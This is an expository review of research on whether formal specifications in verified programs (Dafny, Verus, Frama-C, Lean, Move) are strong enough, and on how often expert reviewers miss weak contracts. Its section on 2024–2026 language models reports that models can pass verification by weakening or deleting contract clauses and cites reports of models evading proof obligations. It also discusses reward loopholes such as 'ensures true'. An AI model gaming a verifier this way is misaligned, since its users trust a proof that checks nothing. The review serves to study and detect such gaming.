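The automatic search certified 91.3% of the methods. Silva and colleagues certified four of the rest by hand and gave 336 to a language-model agent, for about 27 cents each. The same validator checked the agent's certificates, so they did not have to trust the agent. The automatic search missed weak specifications mainly because it lacked suitable inputs. For 107 of the missed specifications, it found no input that satisfied the precondition. For another 96, it tried at least 50 inputs and found mutants that verified, but these behaved like the original on every input tried.

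For 324 of the methods without an automatic certificate, DafnyCert instead used the share of mutants that failed verification, as FormalBench does, and classified a specification as strong only if every mutant failed. This worked hardly better than chance. Of the 72 strong specifications in this group, 61 had a surviving mutant, because some mutants behave like the original. For 21 of the weak specifications, no mutant survived, because the tool had not generated one that the contract accepts. These are the hardest cases, so the score would do better on a typical specification, but they show that the presence or absence of surviving mutants alone cannot establish whether a specification is strong.

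Silva and colleagues assumed that programs are deterministic, so the definition does not cover randomized algorithms. They also excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify. They expect industrial code to be harder to certify because it has more shared data and a more complex structure.

### Comparing the specification with something other than the intention

A specification can have a certificate of strength and still describe the wrong task, because the certificate is based on the specification alone. For example, suppose the absolute-value method has the postcondition `ensures y == x` and the program is `y := x`. Dafny verifies the program, and the harness proves that every input has exactly one acceptable output, but the method returns −3 for −3. In Dafny-Synthesis, Silva and colleagues found a real specification that allowed one output for every input but not the output that the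 task described.

Mutating the specification has the same limitation, because it compares the specification with the program and may find no difference if both contain the same mistake. Program mutants can show that a contract is loose, but not whether its author intended it to be. For example, the contract of the method that may return any valid index would be certified as weak, even if the author intended that freedom. Lahiri had considered scoring contracts by whether they allow only the expected output, but rejected the idea partly because both [4, 5] and [5, 4] are acceptable answers to the shared-elements task.

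Tests come closest to the author's intention because someone wrote them with the task in mind, but they cover only a few inputs and can be wrong. Lahiri's tool rejected several specifications that reviewers had labelled strong, and he traced this to mistakes people made when copying tests from Python to Dafny. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25, so the tool reported a correct specification as faulty.

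## 2024–2026: language models that write the specification as well as the code

People wrote the contracts of IronFleet and the AWS Encryption SDK. A language model can now write the program, its contract and the proof together, and researchers often measure success by how many of the results the verifier accepts. The model can therefore get past a failed proof by weakening the contract. If the verifier can't prove the permutation clause of a sorting contract, for example, the model can correct the program, add steps to the proof or delete the clause, and deleting the clause takes the least work. The person who asked for the program may learn only that the program passed verification.

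In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues checked the contracts in programs accepted by Verus, a verifier for Rust. They collected 13,716 files, each with a contract and a proof, that language models had written for 762 tasks. Verus accepted 7,081 files that contained the function the task asked for. Wang and colleagues then looked for vacuous contracts, tested each contract on correct and wrong cases, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks. Many of the others failed only because Verus couldn't complete a proof, which doesn't show that the contracts differ. But in about a quarter of the accepted files, the checks either found a concrete case that the contract wrongly allowed or rejected, or proved part of the contract vacuous.

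Acceptance still carried some information. Verus proved 46.8% of the accepted contracts equivalent to the reference, against 14.5% of those whose proofs had failed. Acceptance was less reliable for comparing generation methods. Using GPT-4o, a method called AutoVerus got more of its files accepted than one called StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%), but 12.6% of the AutoVerus contracts had a postcondition that Verus could prove true of every output, against 0.4% for StarVerus. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoVerus, which was built to prove contracts supplied by someone else, and it doesn't show that the model dropped clauses in order to pass. Wang and colleagues note that researchers have also seen models evade proof obligations, which inflates measured accuracy.

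### Programs that verified without a postcondition

A very high acceptance rate can mean that the verifier had little to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a published system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on three collections of short programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem. They counted how many verified programs had any `ensures` clause, and how many had one that used a predicate or function defined in the accompanying specification.

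| Collection | Attempts | Verified | Verified programs with any `ensures` clause | Verified programs whose `ensures` clause uses a defined predicate or function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the verified programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved nothing about their answers. Even so, 1,519 of the 1,625 verified programs passed HumanEval's own tests. Only 1,270 programs passed HumanEval+, which adds more tests for the same problems, so at least 355 verified programs gave a wrong answer on some input.

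The prompt explains much of this. Vempaty and colleagues copied it from the original system, and its worked example contains a method with no postcondition and a main program full of `expect` statements. An `expect` statement states what a particular call should return. Dafny assumes it during verification, and the compiled program checks it when it runs. The example showed the model how to write tests, and the model followed it. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of summarizing such a system by its acceptance rate, not the system itself. They tried only one model and did not compare prompts, so their result doesn't show that Opus 4.7 leaves out postconditions when asked for them.

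Their check is also purely syntactic. It rejects `ensures r == 2 * x`, which allows exactly one output, because the clause uses no defined predicate, yet it accepts a clause whose predicate is true of everything. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of programs with an adequate specification. The 5.3% is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on where a predicate is defined.

On HumanEval, 80.2% of programs with a postcondition passed the tests, compared with 94.2% of programs without one. The other two collections showed smaller differences in the same direction. This comparison can't show that writing postconditions harms the code, because the two groups may differ in the difficulty of their problems and only 86 of the HumanEval programs had a postcondition.

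### Checking the contract after verification

Vempaty and colleagues had devised the check for their own system, VCG, which divides the work among several language-model agents. One of them, SpecAgent, writes the Dafny specification, and others write the implementation and repair it until Dafny accepts it. This division allows a new kind of failure, in which the implementation verifies against a contract that ignores what SpecAgent wrote. In one early case, the specification defined a predicate for the correct answer, but the method's contract contained only `ensures result >= 0`, and the method returned 0. Dafny does not reject a program for leaving a predicate unused.

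In an internal audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the check, although Vempaty and colleagues caution that they would need the original records to validate this figure. VCG now runs the check on each component that Dafny accepts and has the agents repair any component that fails. The check takes less than a hundredth of a second. All 18,008 verified components in the study passed it.

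The check doesn't show whether the predicate is right, so Vempaty and colleagues ran the programs on hidden tests. They used two sets of Rust problems, for which VCG verifies every component and outputs no unverified code. On the first set, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts verified completely, and 124 of these (11.48%) failed a hidden test. On the second, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts verified completely, and 229 of these (14.82%) failed. The failures could come from weak specifications, the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. Vempaty and colleagues did not sort them by cause.

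Vempaty and colleagues had more direct evidence about the specifications in the second set, which came from the VeriContest benchmark. VeriContest turns each postcondition into a program and runs it on correct and wrong outputs, and it compares each precondition with a reference. They applied both checks to 1,316 programs that had passed verification and the hidden tests, and only 535 passed. In the other 781 cases, the code gave the right answers but the specification was too weak, too strong or otherwise mismatched. Anyone who later replaced the code and relied on the proof to catch mistakes would be depending on a faulty specification.

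### Conditions that are nearly right

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specification writing separately, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Each model read the problem in English and wrote only the precondition and postcondition, for Verus. It could run a command to try its draft on three sample cases, and it had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem.

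The wrong outputs came from contestants' programs on Codeforces, where a contestant can "hack" a rival's solution that has passed the official tests by finding an input on which it fails. When the rival's program gives a wrong answer, the input and that answer make a test that a good postcondition should reject. Lahiri's tool made wrong outputs by slightly changing correct ones, whereas these came from programs that contestants had submitted as correct. Each problem had 55 wrong outputs on average, along with inputs that the precondition should reject and correct cases that the specification should accept.

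One problem asks for a way to divide the whole numbers from l to r into pairs, so that the two numbers in each pair have no common divisor greater than 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that required each pair to contain at least one odd number:

```
p.a % 2 != 0 || p.b % 2 != 0
```

Two even numbers share the divisor 2, so this condition is necessary, but it isn't sufficient. For the numbers 3 to 6, there are three ways to form pairs:

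| Pairs | No common divisor | At least one odd number in each pair |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (5, 6) | yes | yes |
| (3, 5) and (4, 6) | no | no |
| (3, 6) and (4, 5) | no | yes |

The postcondition accepts (3, 6) although 3 divides both numbers. This error is easy to overlook because the obvious correct program pairs each number with its neighbour. Neighbours never share a divisor greater than 1, and one of them is always odd, so comparing the condition with that program doesn't reveal the error.

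In another problem, the task is to choose four sticks from a list of lengths to form a rectangle with the smallest value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function that compares two rectangles by this value but never used it in the postcondition, so its contract accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. For one list it accepted sides of 9 and 15, with a value of about 17.1, although the list also contained four sticks of length 1, which give 16. A reader who noticed the comparison function could easily assume that the postcondition used it.

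The *VerusEval* contract for a shortest list requires the result to have the minimum length but not to belong to the collection, whereas the rectangle contract requires the sticks to come from the list but not to be the best choice. Kimi K2.6, an open-weights model, wrote a contract for the rectangle that omits both conditions and requires only that the four numbers form two equal pairs. A program that always returns four zeros satisfies it, just as a matrix of zeros satisfied Gerhart's specification of a magic square.

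Models also wrote postconditions that rejected correct answers. For a problem about counting points inside overlapping circles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a long calculation into its postcondition, which rejected the correct answer of 13 for a case with two small circles. This kind of mistake usually comes to light because a correct program won't verify against the postcondition, whereas a postcondition that accepts a wrong answer causes no such failure.

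Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, with specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 57.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, while three open-weight models got between 21.5% and 25.5%. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only the cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6%. On nearly a fifth of the problems, its specification accepted every valid case but also at least one invalid input or output. The three sample cases that a model could try were all valid, so they could not reveal this error, and even `ensures true` would have passed them.

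GPT-5.3-Codex could usually solve the problems it failed to specify correctly, so the difficulty of the problems themselves doesn't explain most of the failures. It wrote a faulty specification for 245 problems. For 187 of these, all with only one correct answer for each input, Agarwal and colleagues also had a Python program by the same model, and 153 of those programs passed their tests.

The model was also unreliable at reviewing its own specifications. Agarwal and colleagues showed it the English problem, a few tests and the specification it had written, and asked whether the specification was correct. It approved 49 of 191 specifications that had failed a test (25.7%). When they ran the benchmark three times, the model succeeded on about 57% of the problems in each run, but on only 34.8% in all three. A single good specification is therefore weak evidence that the model will write another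 for the same task.

These are self-contained contest problems, described more exactly than most software is. The tests are also finite, so some specifications that passed may still have gaps.

### Specifications written from faulty code

Models in *Verus-SpecGym* saw only the problem description in English, but developers often already have the code and want a specification to check it against. If the code is wrong, a good specification should make verification fail.

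Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. They gave a model the English requirement and one program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification that Frama-C, a verifier for C, could check. They used three models, with extended reasoning switched off.

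| Model | Correct programs that verified (of 500) | Faulty programs that verified (of 903) | Faulty programs that got a faithful specification (of 903) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 (14.6%) | 83 (9.2%) | 222 (24.6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 235 (26.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |

Few programs verified, whether faulty or correct. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, more than half of the programs that verified were faulty. That share depends on the benchmark, in which 64% of the programs are faulty, but the verification rates were also not far apart, at 9.2% for faulty programs and 14.6% for correct ones. A developer would learn little from such a proof. A proof with GPT-5.5's specification was better evidence, since a correct program was about seven times as likely as a faulty one to verify.

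A failed proof did not necessarily expose the fault. Across the three models, 1,545 specifications were valid Frama-C input and failed verification on a faulty program. Wang, Chen and colleagues classified 676 as faithful to the requirement. Another 368 described the task wrongly, and their method couldn't classify the remaining 501. Some of those, especially the ones GPT-5.5 wrote, may be good specifications that were too complex for the method.

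Of the 185 specifications that let a faulty program pass, 74 were too weak to detect the fault and 111 were "misled", meaning that they described what the faulty program does. Wang, Chen and colleagues assigned these labels by running each program on up to 40 tests and recording which results the specification accepted. The labels agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample of 150, but the reviewers also found more misled specifications than weak ones.

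DafnyCert could certify some misled postconditions as strong, like the absolute-value contract `ensures y == x`. One of the correct programs shows how easily such a postcondition could arise. The program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped figure. A diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each later order adds all the cells adjacent to the previous one, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. The code returns 2n(n−1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition:

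```
ensures \result == 2*n*(n-1)+1;
```

Frama-C immediately proved the postcondition copied from the code. When the model also saw the English requirement, it defined the count step by step, as the requirement does. This second specification describes the task more fully, but Frama-C couldn't prove that the correct program's formula gives the same number. If the programmer had forgotten to add 1, a postcondition copied from the code would have contained the same error, and the proof would have succeeded for a program that returns 4 when the answer should be 5.

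The overall results for correct programs show the same pattern. Specifications written from the code alone verified in 22.7% of cases, those written from the code and the requirement in 18.5%, and those written from the requirement and the function's signature in 9.3%. The code supplies details that a proof needs, such as how the loops work, so hiding it from the model lowers the verification rate, but a model that sees the code may write a specification that repeats the program's mistakes.

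### Remedies in generation and training

Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to keep the benefit of showing the model the code while avoiding the risk. In their procedure, RULER, the model first works out the precondition and postcondition from the English requirement alone, then sees the code and writes the full specification. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts, and fewer correct programs verified than before.

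Adding rounds of repair helped more. After each round, Frama-C reports its result and a language model judges whether the specification matches the requirement. The judge can stop the repairs even if the proof has failed, so the specification need not be weakened until it passes. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose to 799 (29.5%), and the share of correct programs that verified rose from 18.5% to 24.3%.

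The gain was uneven. With GPT-5.5, repair reduced the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 256 to 251. The number was highest after the first round and then fell, because the judge did not reliably stop when the specification was right and later rounds sometimes replaced a faithful specification with an unfaithful one.

A wrong output that the contract accepts shows a flaw in the contract more clearly than a failed proof does. Wang and colleagues recommend in *VerusEval* that systems return such cases to the model and verify the revised contract again. For the shortest-list contract, the system could return the wrong answer `[9]`, which shows that the membership clause is missing. The verifier's messages can't show this because the verifier has already accepted the file.

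SpecRL, by Huang and colleagues, applies the same idea in training by rewarding a model for specifications that reject wrong outputs. If the model were rewarded only for passing verification, `ensures true` would earn as much as an exact postcondition. If the wrong outputs for the `Max` contract discussed earlier include 100, adding the missing membership clause earns a higher reward, so training favors the clause even though it gives the verifier more to prove.

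Rewarding a contract only for rejecting wrong outputs would create a new loophole, because `ensures false` rejects every output. Requiring the program to verify as well closes this loophole, except when the contract has a precondition that no input can satisfy. Wang and colleagues guard against a similar trick in their tests by counting a wrong output as rejected only if the input satisfies the precondition.

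The reward also depends on which wrong outputs the training includes, and *VerusEval* gives an idea of how many weak postconditions they miss. Wang and colleagues took contracts they had proved equivalent to the reference and weakened the postconditions, keeping only changes that Verus still accepted. With about five wrong outputs per task, their tests caught 171 of 191 changes that loosened a comparison, for example from `>` to `>=`, but only 163 of 224 that deleted a whole clause. Deleting a clause is also the simplest way for a model to get past a failed proof.

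More wrong outputs would narrow that gap, but they wouldn't help with misled specifications, because Huang and colleagues treat the program's own output as correct. If the diamond program lacked its final `+ 1`, the correct count of 5 would count as wrong, and a postcondition would earn credit for rejecting it.

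## Why the gaps survive expert review

Most of the cases so far show that a gap reached print, but not how often a reader who looks for gaps finds them. Certificates of weakness and strength, which anyone can recheck with Dafny, now make it possible to mark reviewers' judgements right or wrong.

### Marking the reviewers

Dafny-Synthesis, one of the two collections that Silva and colleagues certified, came with human-assigned labels. In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024), Misu, Lopes and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 to write Dafny methods for short programming tasks. Because a method with a trivial contract, or none, also passes verification, two of them read every verified method and tagged its postcondition as strong, weak or wrong. Both had practice from spending about 220 hours writing 50 verified programs for the same project. They tagged independently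 and consulted reference solutions when in doubt. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.94.

The certificates contradict 20 of the 218 labels. Nineteen of those labels were "strong", but the certificates prove the specifications weak. The other label was "weak", which still fits the task because the specification allows exactly one output and that output is wrong.

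The overall error rate of 9.2% understates how often the reviewers missed gaps. Silva and colleagues' counts imply that the reviewers labeled 185 specifications "strong" and 33 "weak". Of the 51 that turned out to be weak, they recognized 32 and missed 19, or more than a third. The two reviewers rarely disagreed, so they probably missed most of the 19 together, and a second reader with the same background added little protection.

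Some of the 19 may be defensible, because some tasks have several right answers. Silva and colleagues inspected the single weak-to-strong case by hand but do not report doing so for the other 19.

The next table adds three collections. The figures for VERINA and CLEVER, two Lean benchmarks, come from *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng et al., 2026).

| Collection | Who or what vouched for the specifications | Presented as adequate | Found to allow extra outputs |
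|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny-Synthesis | Two researchers, reading independently | 185 | 19 (10.3%) |
| VeriEquivBench, files with one method | A step in a language model's workflow | 359 | 252 (70.2%) |
| VERINA | The benchmark's builders, by hand | 189 | 12 (6.3%) |
| CLEVER | The benchmark's builders | 161 | 16 (9.9%) |

The VeriEquivBench figure is so high because nobody had judged the specifications, and the labels only show which step produced them. A language model first translated each task description into a specification, which did not have to verify and was labeled "strong". The model then wrote verified code for the same task, and that code's specification was labeled "weak". Across the benchmark, certificates contradict 618 of 3,692 labels (16.7%), but many files contain several methods under one label, so the table uses only files with a single method. In those files, 88 of the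 1,175 specifications labeled "weak" were strong. Silva and colleagues compared ten of these with the task descriptions, and all ten matched. For five of the ten, the supposedly strong counterpart had no postcondition.

VERINA and CLEVER are better evidence about experts, because their specifications serve as the reference for judging everyone else's. Feng and colleagues tested them with the random method that Sergey described in his blog post. His figure of 10% for overly weak specifications is slightly too high. The detailed counts give 28 of 350 (8%), or 34 (9.7%) if other kinds of faults are included. VERINA's builders acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16 faults reported. CLEVER's builders acknowledged all 18 but had not yet released fixes.

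The benchmark builders already had what they needed to find most of these faults. Feng and colleagues used the test cases that came with the benchmarks, and random testing found 13 faults in VERINA in nine minutes of computing.

### The common-elements contract

The reviewers of Dafny-Synthesis labeled GPT-4's contract for finding the elements that two arrays share "strong", though it scored 0.6 in Lahiri's test. In English, its first clause is "everything in the result is in both arrays". Most people would describe the task in much the same way, which may be why the reviewers didn't notice that the contract lacks the converse, that everything in both arrays is in the result. Without it, the empty list passes for every pair of arrays. Replacing `==>` with `<==>` would add the converse, but DafnyCert would still certify the contract as weak because the shared elements could come in any order.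 A reviewer can reasonably accept that looseness.

Lahiri found two similar cases, both labeled "strong", among the 64 specifications that his tool could handle. One method should return the largest difference between any two elements of a list, but its contract requires only that no difference exceed the result. For [1, 2, 5], the answer is 4, but the contract also accepts 100. The other method should return the elements of one array that are not in a second. Its contract requires only that every element of the result be in the first array and not in the second, so the empty list again satisfies it.

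The reviewers did catch cruder gaps. One contract they tagged as weak, for counting substrings, required only a non-negative count. Another, for interleaving three sequences of equal length, fixed only the length of the result, so a program that returns the right number of zeros satisfies it. Both postconditions barely connect the output to the contents of the input. Each of the three weak postconditions they missed has a clause that compares the output with the input element by element and is true of a correct answer. Three cases are few, but they suggest that the reviewers checked whether a relational clause was present and true more carefully than whether it was sufficient.

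A postcondition built from implications can also be adequate, so the symbol is a poor warning sign. Misu and colleagues' example of a strong postcondition is for a method that reports whether an array is a min-heap, meaning that no element is larger than the ones below it in a tree. The postcondition has two implications. If the result is true, every element is in order with those below it, and if the result is false, some element is out of order. Together they determine the result. Without the second, `result := false` would verify for every array. A reviewer has to check whether each implication has such a counterpart, and the one in the common-elements contract does not.

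### A missing clause gives the reader nothing to check

A reader can spot a `<` where `<=` belongs by comparing the symbol in the contract with the task. To spot a missing permutation clause, the reader has to list the requirements independently and then notice that one of them has no counterpart in the contract.

The faults in VERINA and CLEVER fit this account. Feng and colleagues found 28 postconditions that were too weak and only five specifications that were wrong or possibly wrong. But ordinary tests could produce the same imbalance even if no one had reviewed the specifications. Tests on correct outputs can't show that a postcondition accepts too much, so benchmark builders who ran their own tests would have removed many of the wrong specifications and few of the weak ones.

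*Persistent Software Errors* (Glass, 1981) reports a well-known count of omissions in code. Glass examined 200 error reports, the 100 most recent from each of two military aircraft software systems already in use. In 60 of them, the programmer had left out logic that the problem required. The next largest category, with 23, was failure to reset data, which Glass considered almost always a kind of omission too. Programmers had used the wrong variable in only ten. In one example, an IF statement should also have tested whether B < C, much as the `Max` contract should also have required the result to be in the array.

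Glass studied errors in programs and did not study how people read specifications. He also did not count the errors that programmers had caught earlier. Omissions might have been just as common among those, in which case they would be no harder to catch than other errors. He devised the categories himself as he read the reports, and an error could fall into more than one.

His remedies included peer review and rigorous tests, especially tests based on comprehensive specifications. Testing of this kind relies on the specification being complete. A tester who derives test cases from a sorting contract without a permutation clause has no reason to check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

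An experiment could separate the effect of reading from these other influences by planting equal numbers of deletions and wrong statements in specifications and counting how many of each the reviewers find. Glass, Silva and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues did not do this, so their results don't show whether people overlook an omission more easily than an equally important mistake. Part of the difficulty doesn't depend on human attention, since the automatic tests in *VerusEval* also missed deleted clauses more often than loosened comparisons.

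### Conventions that the reader supplies

Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that some authors omit a requirement because the name of the task already implies it, as "searching" implies that the table stays the same. A reader can also infer the requirement from the name and then believe that the contract contains it.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), an article about turning informal requests into checkable specifications, contains an example with such a gap. The request is to remove duplicates from a list of integers. One reading keeps a single copy of each number, and another drops every number that occurs more than once. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the first gives [1, 2, 3, 4] and the second gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri offers a two-line Python postcondition for the second reading. The first line requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input, and the second requires the result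 to include every such number. The two lines look like the two halves of an equivalence, and the article does not mention which other outputs they allow.

| Output for [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] | Every number in it occurs once in the input | It has 1, 3 and 4 | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | no | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 4] | yes | yes | yes |
| [4, 3, 1] | yes | yes | yes |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | yes | yes | yes |

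The last output contains a duplicate that the input didn't have, and it passes because both lines count copies only in the input. The postcondition tells the two readings apart, as Lahiri needed, and he didn't present it as a complete contract. Still, few readers would think of [1, 1, 3, 4] as a possible output of a function named `remove_duplicates`. Adding a third line, `assert len(set(result)) == len(result)`, excludes it.

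Readers can also make different assumptions about what a contract leaves unstated. Lahiri illustrates this with the common-elements task again. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], one person might expect [2] and another [2, 2]. GPT-4's contract forbids repeats, but without that clause, two reviewers could each have approved it with a different answer in mind.

These examples show that a convention can hide a gap, but not how often it does. Gerhart and Yelowitz's suggested remedy, a skilled verifier who is naive about the problem, could be tested by having reviewers read the same contracts with or without meaningful names for the method and its variables. If the explanation is right, those who saw only `method M(a, b) returns (r)` should find more gaps, because they could no longer base their assumptions on the name. Neither Gerhart and Yelowitz nor Lahiri tried this.

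### The correct program beside the contract

Misu and colleagues' two reviewers had the verified program in front of them and could consult a reference solution. A reader with a program at hand can easily check a contract by asking whether each clause is true of that program, but Dafny has already verified this. The contract's strength depends on which other programs satisfy it, and the reviewers were not shown any of those.

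A caller can reveal that a postcondition is missing. Misu and colleagues explain Dafny with a method that finds the smallest element of an array. Its two postconditions require the result to be no larger than any element and to be in the array. A main program calls the method on [1, 2, 3] and then asserts `out1 == 1`, which Dafny checks from the contract alone. Without the second postcondition, the method still verifies and still returns 1, but Dafny rejects the assertion because the first postcondition would also allow −5.

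Larger programs already contain callers that can expose a weak contract, because a caller that depends on the missing clause can fail to verify. Benchmark methods usually have no callers. Some verifiers also remove this signal by design. The prover for Move, a blockchain programming language, by default verifies a call using the called function's body, even if that function has a contract. A weak contract can then exist for years without causing any caller to fail verification, unless a developer tells the prover to use the contract instead.

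The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. All 19 certificates that contradicted the label "strong" consist of a second program and an input on which it differs from the first, and the reviewers had neither. But Misu and colleagues did not have a group review the contracts alone, so we can't tell from their study whether seeing the programs made the reviewers less accurate. Seeing them may even have helped, by reminding the reviewers what each method was supposed to do.

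### Taking the proof as approval

Readers may also check a specification less carefully once a proof succeeds. Xu warns in *Not All Move Specifications Are Created Equal* that nobody should trust a "formally verified" stamp without understanding what the specification covers.

Misplaced trust in the verifier can't be the main reason reviewers missed gaps, at least in Dafny-Synthesis. Misu and colleagues reviewed the contracts by hand because they distrusted the verifier's approval. They reported that 48 of the 104 methods GPT-4 got verified from only a task description had no postcondition, and they refused to count those as formally verified. The reviewers who missed the 19 weak specifications were looking for this problem.

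The explanation is more plausible for people who use a specification without reviewing it. In CLEVER, a language model writes its own specification for a task and must prove it equivalent to the reference. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, links the faulty references to this way of scoring. If the reference for a sorting task omitted the permutation clause, a model that included the clause could never prove the two specifications equivalent, because they aren't. A model that made the same omission would pass with a valid proof, so a high score would partly reflect how well a model reproduced the reference's mistakes.

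### Different ideas of what a specification is for

A clause can look like a gap to one person and a complete statement to another. Xu followed the introduction of formal verification in the Diem Payment Network, a payment system that Meta originally developed and whose programs are in Move. The developers had long experience in industry but were new to formal methods, and Xu noticed three views among them:

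- A specification is a contract between the code and the functions that users rely on.
- It extends the type system, adding rules about which values are legal.
- It defines a state machine, with the states the system may be in and the steps it may take.

Under the second view, a postcondition such as `ensures result >= 0` looks complete. A type for non-negative numbers would guarantee the same thing, and people don't expect a type to describe what a function computes. Someone who holds the first view would expect the postcondition to determine the result and see a large gap. Xu doesn't discuss this example, but it shows how a competent author and a competent reviewer could disagree about whether anything is missing.

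Xu was more concerned with clauses that add little assurance. The project had 8,372 lines of specifications. He estimated that about 800 lines guarded the most critical safety properties, such as who may do what, and about 500 helped the prover. Most of the rest were contracts for internal functions, which repeated the code in a different notation. Early on, programmers often changed the code and its contract together. Such contracts can be strong in the mechanical sense, because they allow only what the code does, but they would also repeat its errors. They also make review harder, because a reviewer with limited time has to find the 800 important lines among more than 8,000.

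A specification with several kinds of clause can also have gaps between them. Xu introduces Move with a small example, captioned "fully specified", in which `transfer` moves money from one account to another. Its contract fixes the new balances of the two accounts and doesn't mention any others. A separate system-wide rule is supposed to protect the rest. As Xu explains it, if one account's balance falls, another must rise by the same amount and all remaining accounts must stay the same.

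A transfer of 0 lowers nobody's balance, so the system-wide rule about falling balances doesn't apply. A version of `transfer` could therefore work correctly for positive amounts but, when the amount is 0, raise some third account's balance to the permitted maximum. It would still satisfy the contract, because the two named accounts keep their balances, and the rule that every balance must lie between 5 and 10,000. A reader can miss this by assuming, when checking the contract, that the system-wide rule covers the other accounts or, when checking that rule, that the contract covers every transfer.

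Xu's paper is an experience report. It doesn't count how many developers held each view or measure whether developers with one view wrote weaker contracts than the others. IronFleet is still the clearest case of such a difference affecting a judgement. Its developers and outside examiners disagreed about whether the specification should have covered duplicate requests.

### How well do people read formal specifications?

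Sergey thinks the most reliable check is for an expert to compare the formal statement with the informal intention, and adds that reading such statements fluently takes considerable training. Both points are his professional judgement, and his post reports no test of readers. Misu and colleagues' figure of 220 hours for 50 small programs is for the time spent writing specifications and proofs, which is a different skill from reading them.

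The marked labels are the closest thing to a reading test, and they only partly support Sergey's view. Trained readers found 32 of the 51 weak specifications, so expert review helps, but an expert who misses more than a third is not a reliable final check. Lack of fluency doesn't seem to explain the errors, because the contracts that the reviewers misjudged use the same quantifiers and implications as the min-heap contract that they judged correctly.

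Sergey also wrote that people are still better than machines at turning English into clean formal statements, but Feng and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Their tool, LeetProof, used a language model to write specifications for 188 of VERINA's tasks. They judged that these specifications departed from the intended meaning in five tasks (2.6%), while 16 of the benchmark's hand-written specifications (8.5%) had faults.

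The comparison somewhat favors LeetProof. Feng and colleagues counted its specification and the reference as right whenever the two were provably equivalent, as in 150 tasks, so they would have missed any gap the two shared. LeetProof had also tested its specifications for extra outputs before the comparison, and VERINA's references contained faults that the same tests could find. LeetProof's five remaining errors all made a specification too strict, which suggests that the testing had removed the kind of error that experts tend to leave in.

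### What helps reviewers

Readers seem to judge concrete examples better than general statements. Lahiri summarizes a controlled study of TiCoder, a system that asks developers about tests while a language model writes code. TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the developer a test, such as the claim that the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] are [2, 2], and the developer answers yes, no or undefined. TiCoder then discards the candidates that conflict with the approved tests.

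Fifteen professional developers judged whether AI-generated code was right. Their judgments were correct 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported a lower mental load with TiCoder, and most preferred working with it. Lahiri calls the study small, and its tasks came from programming benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from TiCoder discarding bad candidates, which leaves developers with better code to judge.

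The developers in this study judged code with the help of tests and were not asked to read postconditions, but the method would carry over easily. For the common-elements contract, a tool could find an output that the contract accepts but the original program doesn't return, then ask a reviewer whether [4] is a right answer for [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10]. Someone who can't read Dafny could answer that. DafnyCert's certificates of weakness already contain an input and two different outputs, but Silva and colleagues did not test whether showing them to reviewers improves their judgements.

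An independent second version of the specification, which Gerhart and Yelowitz had recommended, also helps. Random testing alone exposed 13 faults in VERINA, and comparing the references with LeetProof's versions brought the total to 16. The tests took nine minutes and the comparison took about eight hours. The comparison can also miss a fault when both versions lack the same clause, a weakness that Misu and colleagues' two reviewers illustrate.

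Xu proposes reducing what reviewers have to read. If a specification language distinguished the clauses that capture requirements from those that only help the prover or repeat the code, an auditor could concentrate on the first group. He estimates that reviewers who study N lines of specification constraining 10N lines of code get a tenfold return on their effort. However, the clauses would have to be marked correctly, and the marking wouldn't reveal a requirement that nobody had written down.

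Reviewers can't tell from any of these aids whether the author left a gap on purpose. Ji built a tool called Fast that changes the code, keeps the variants that still conform to the specification, and uses the project's existing tests to try to infer whether the gap is intentional or a mistake. It helped confirm 13 blind spots in the specification of one open-source verified project and 21 in another. If a test fails on a variant, that is good evidence that somebody cared about the behaviour the variant changed. If every test passes, the author may not have cared about that behaviour, or may have forgotten it in both the tests and the specification.

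## When a weak postcondition is the right one

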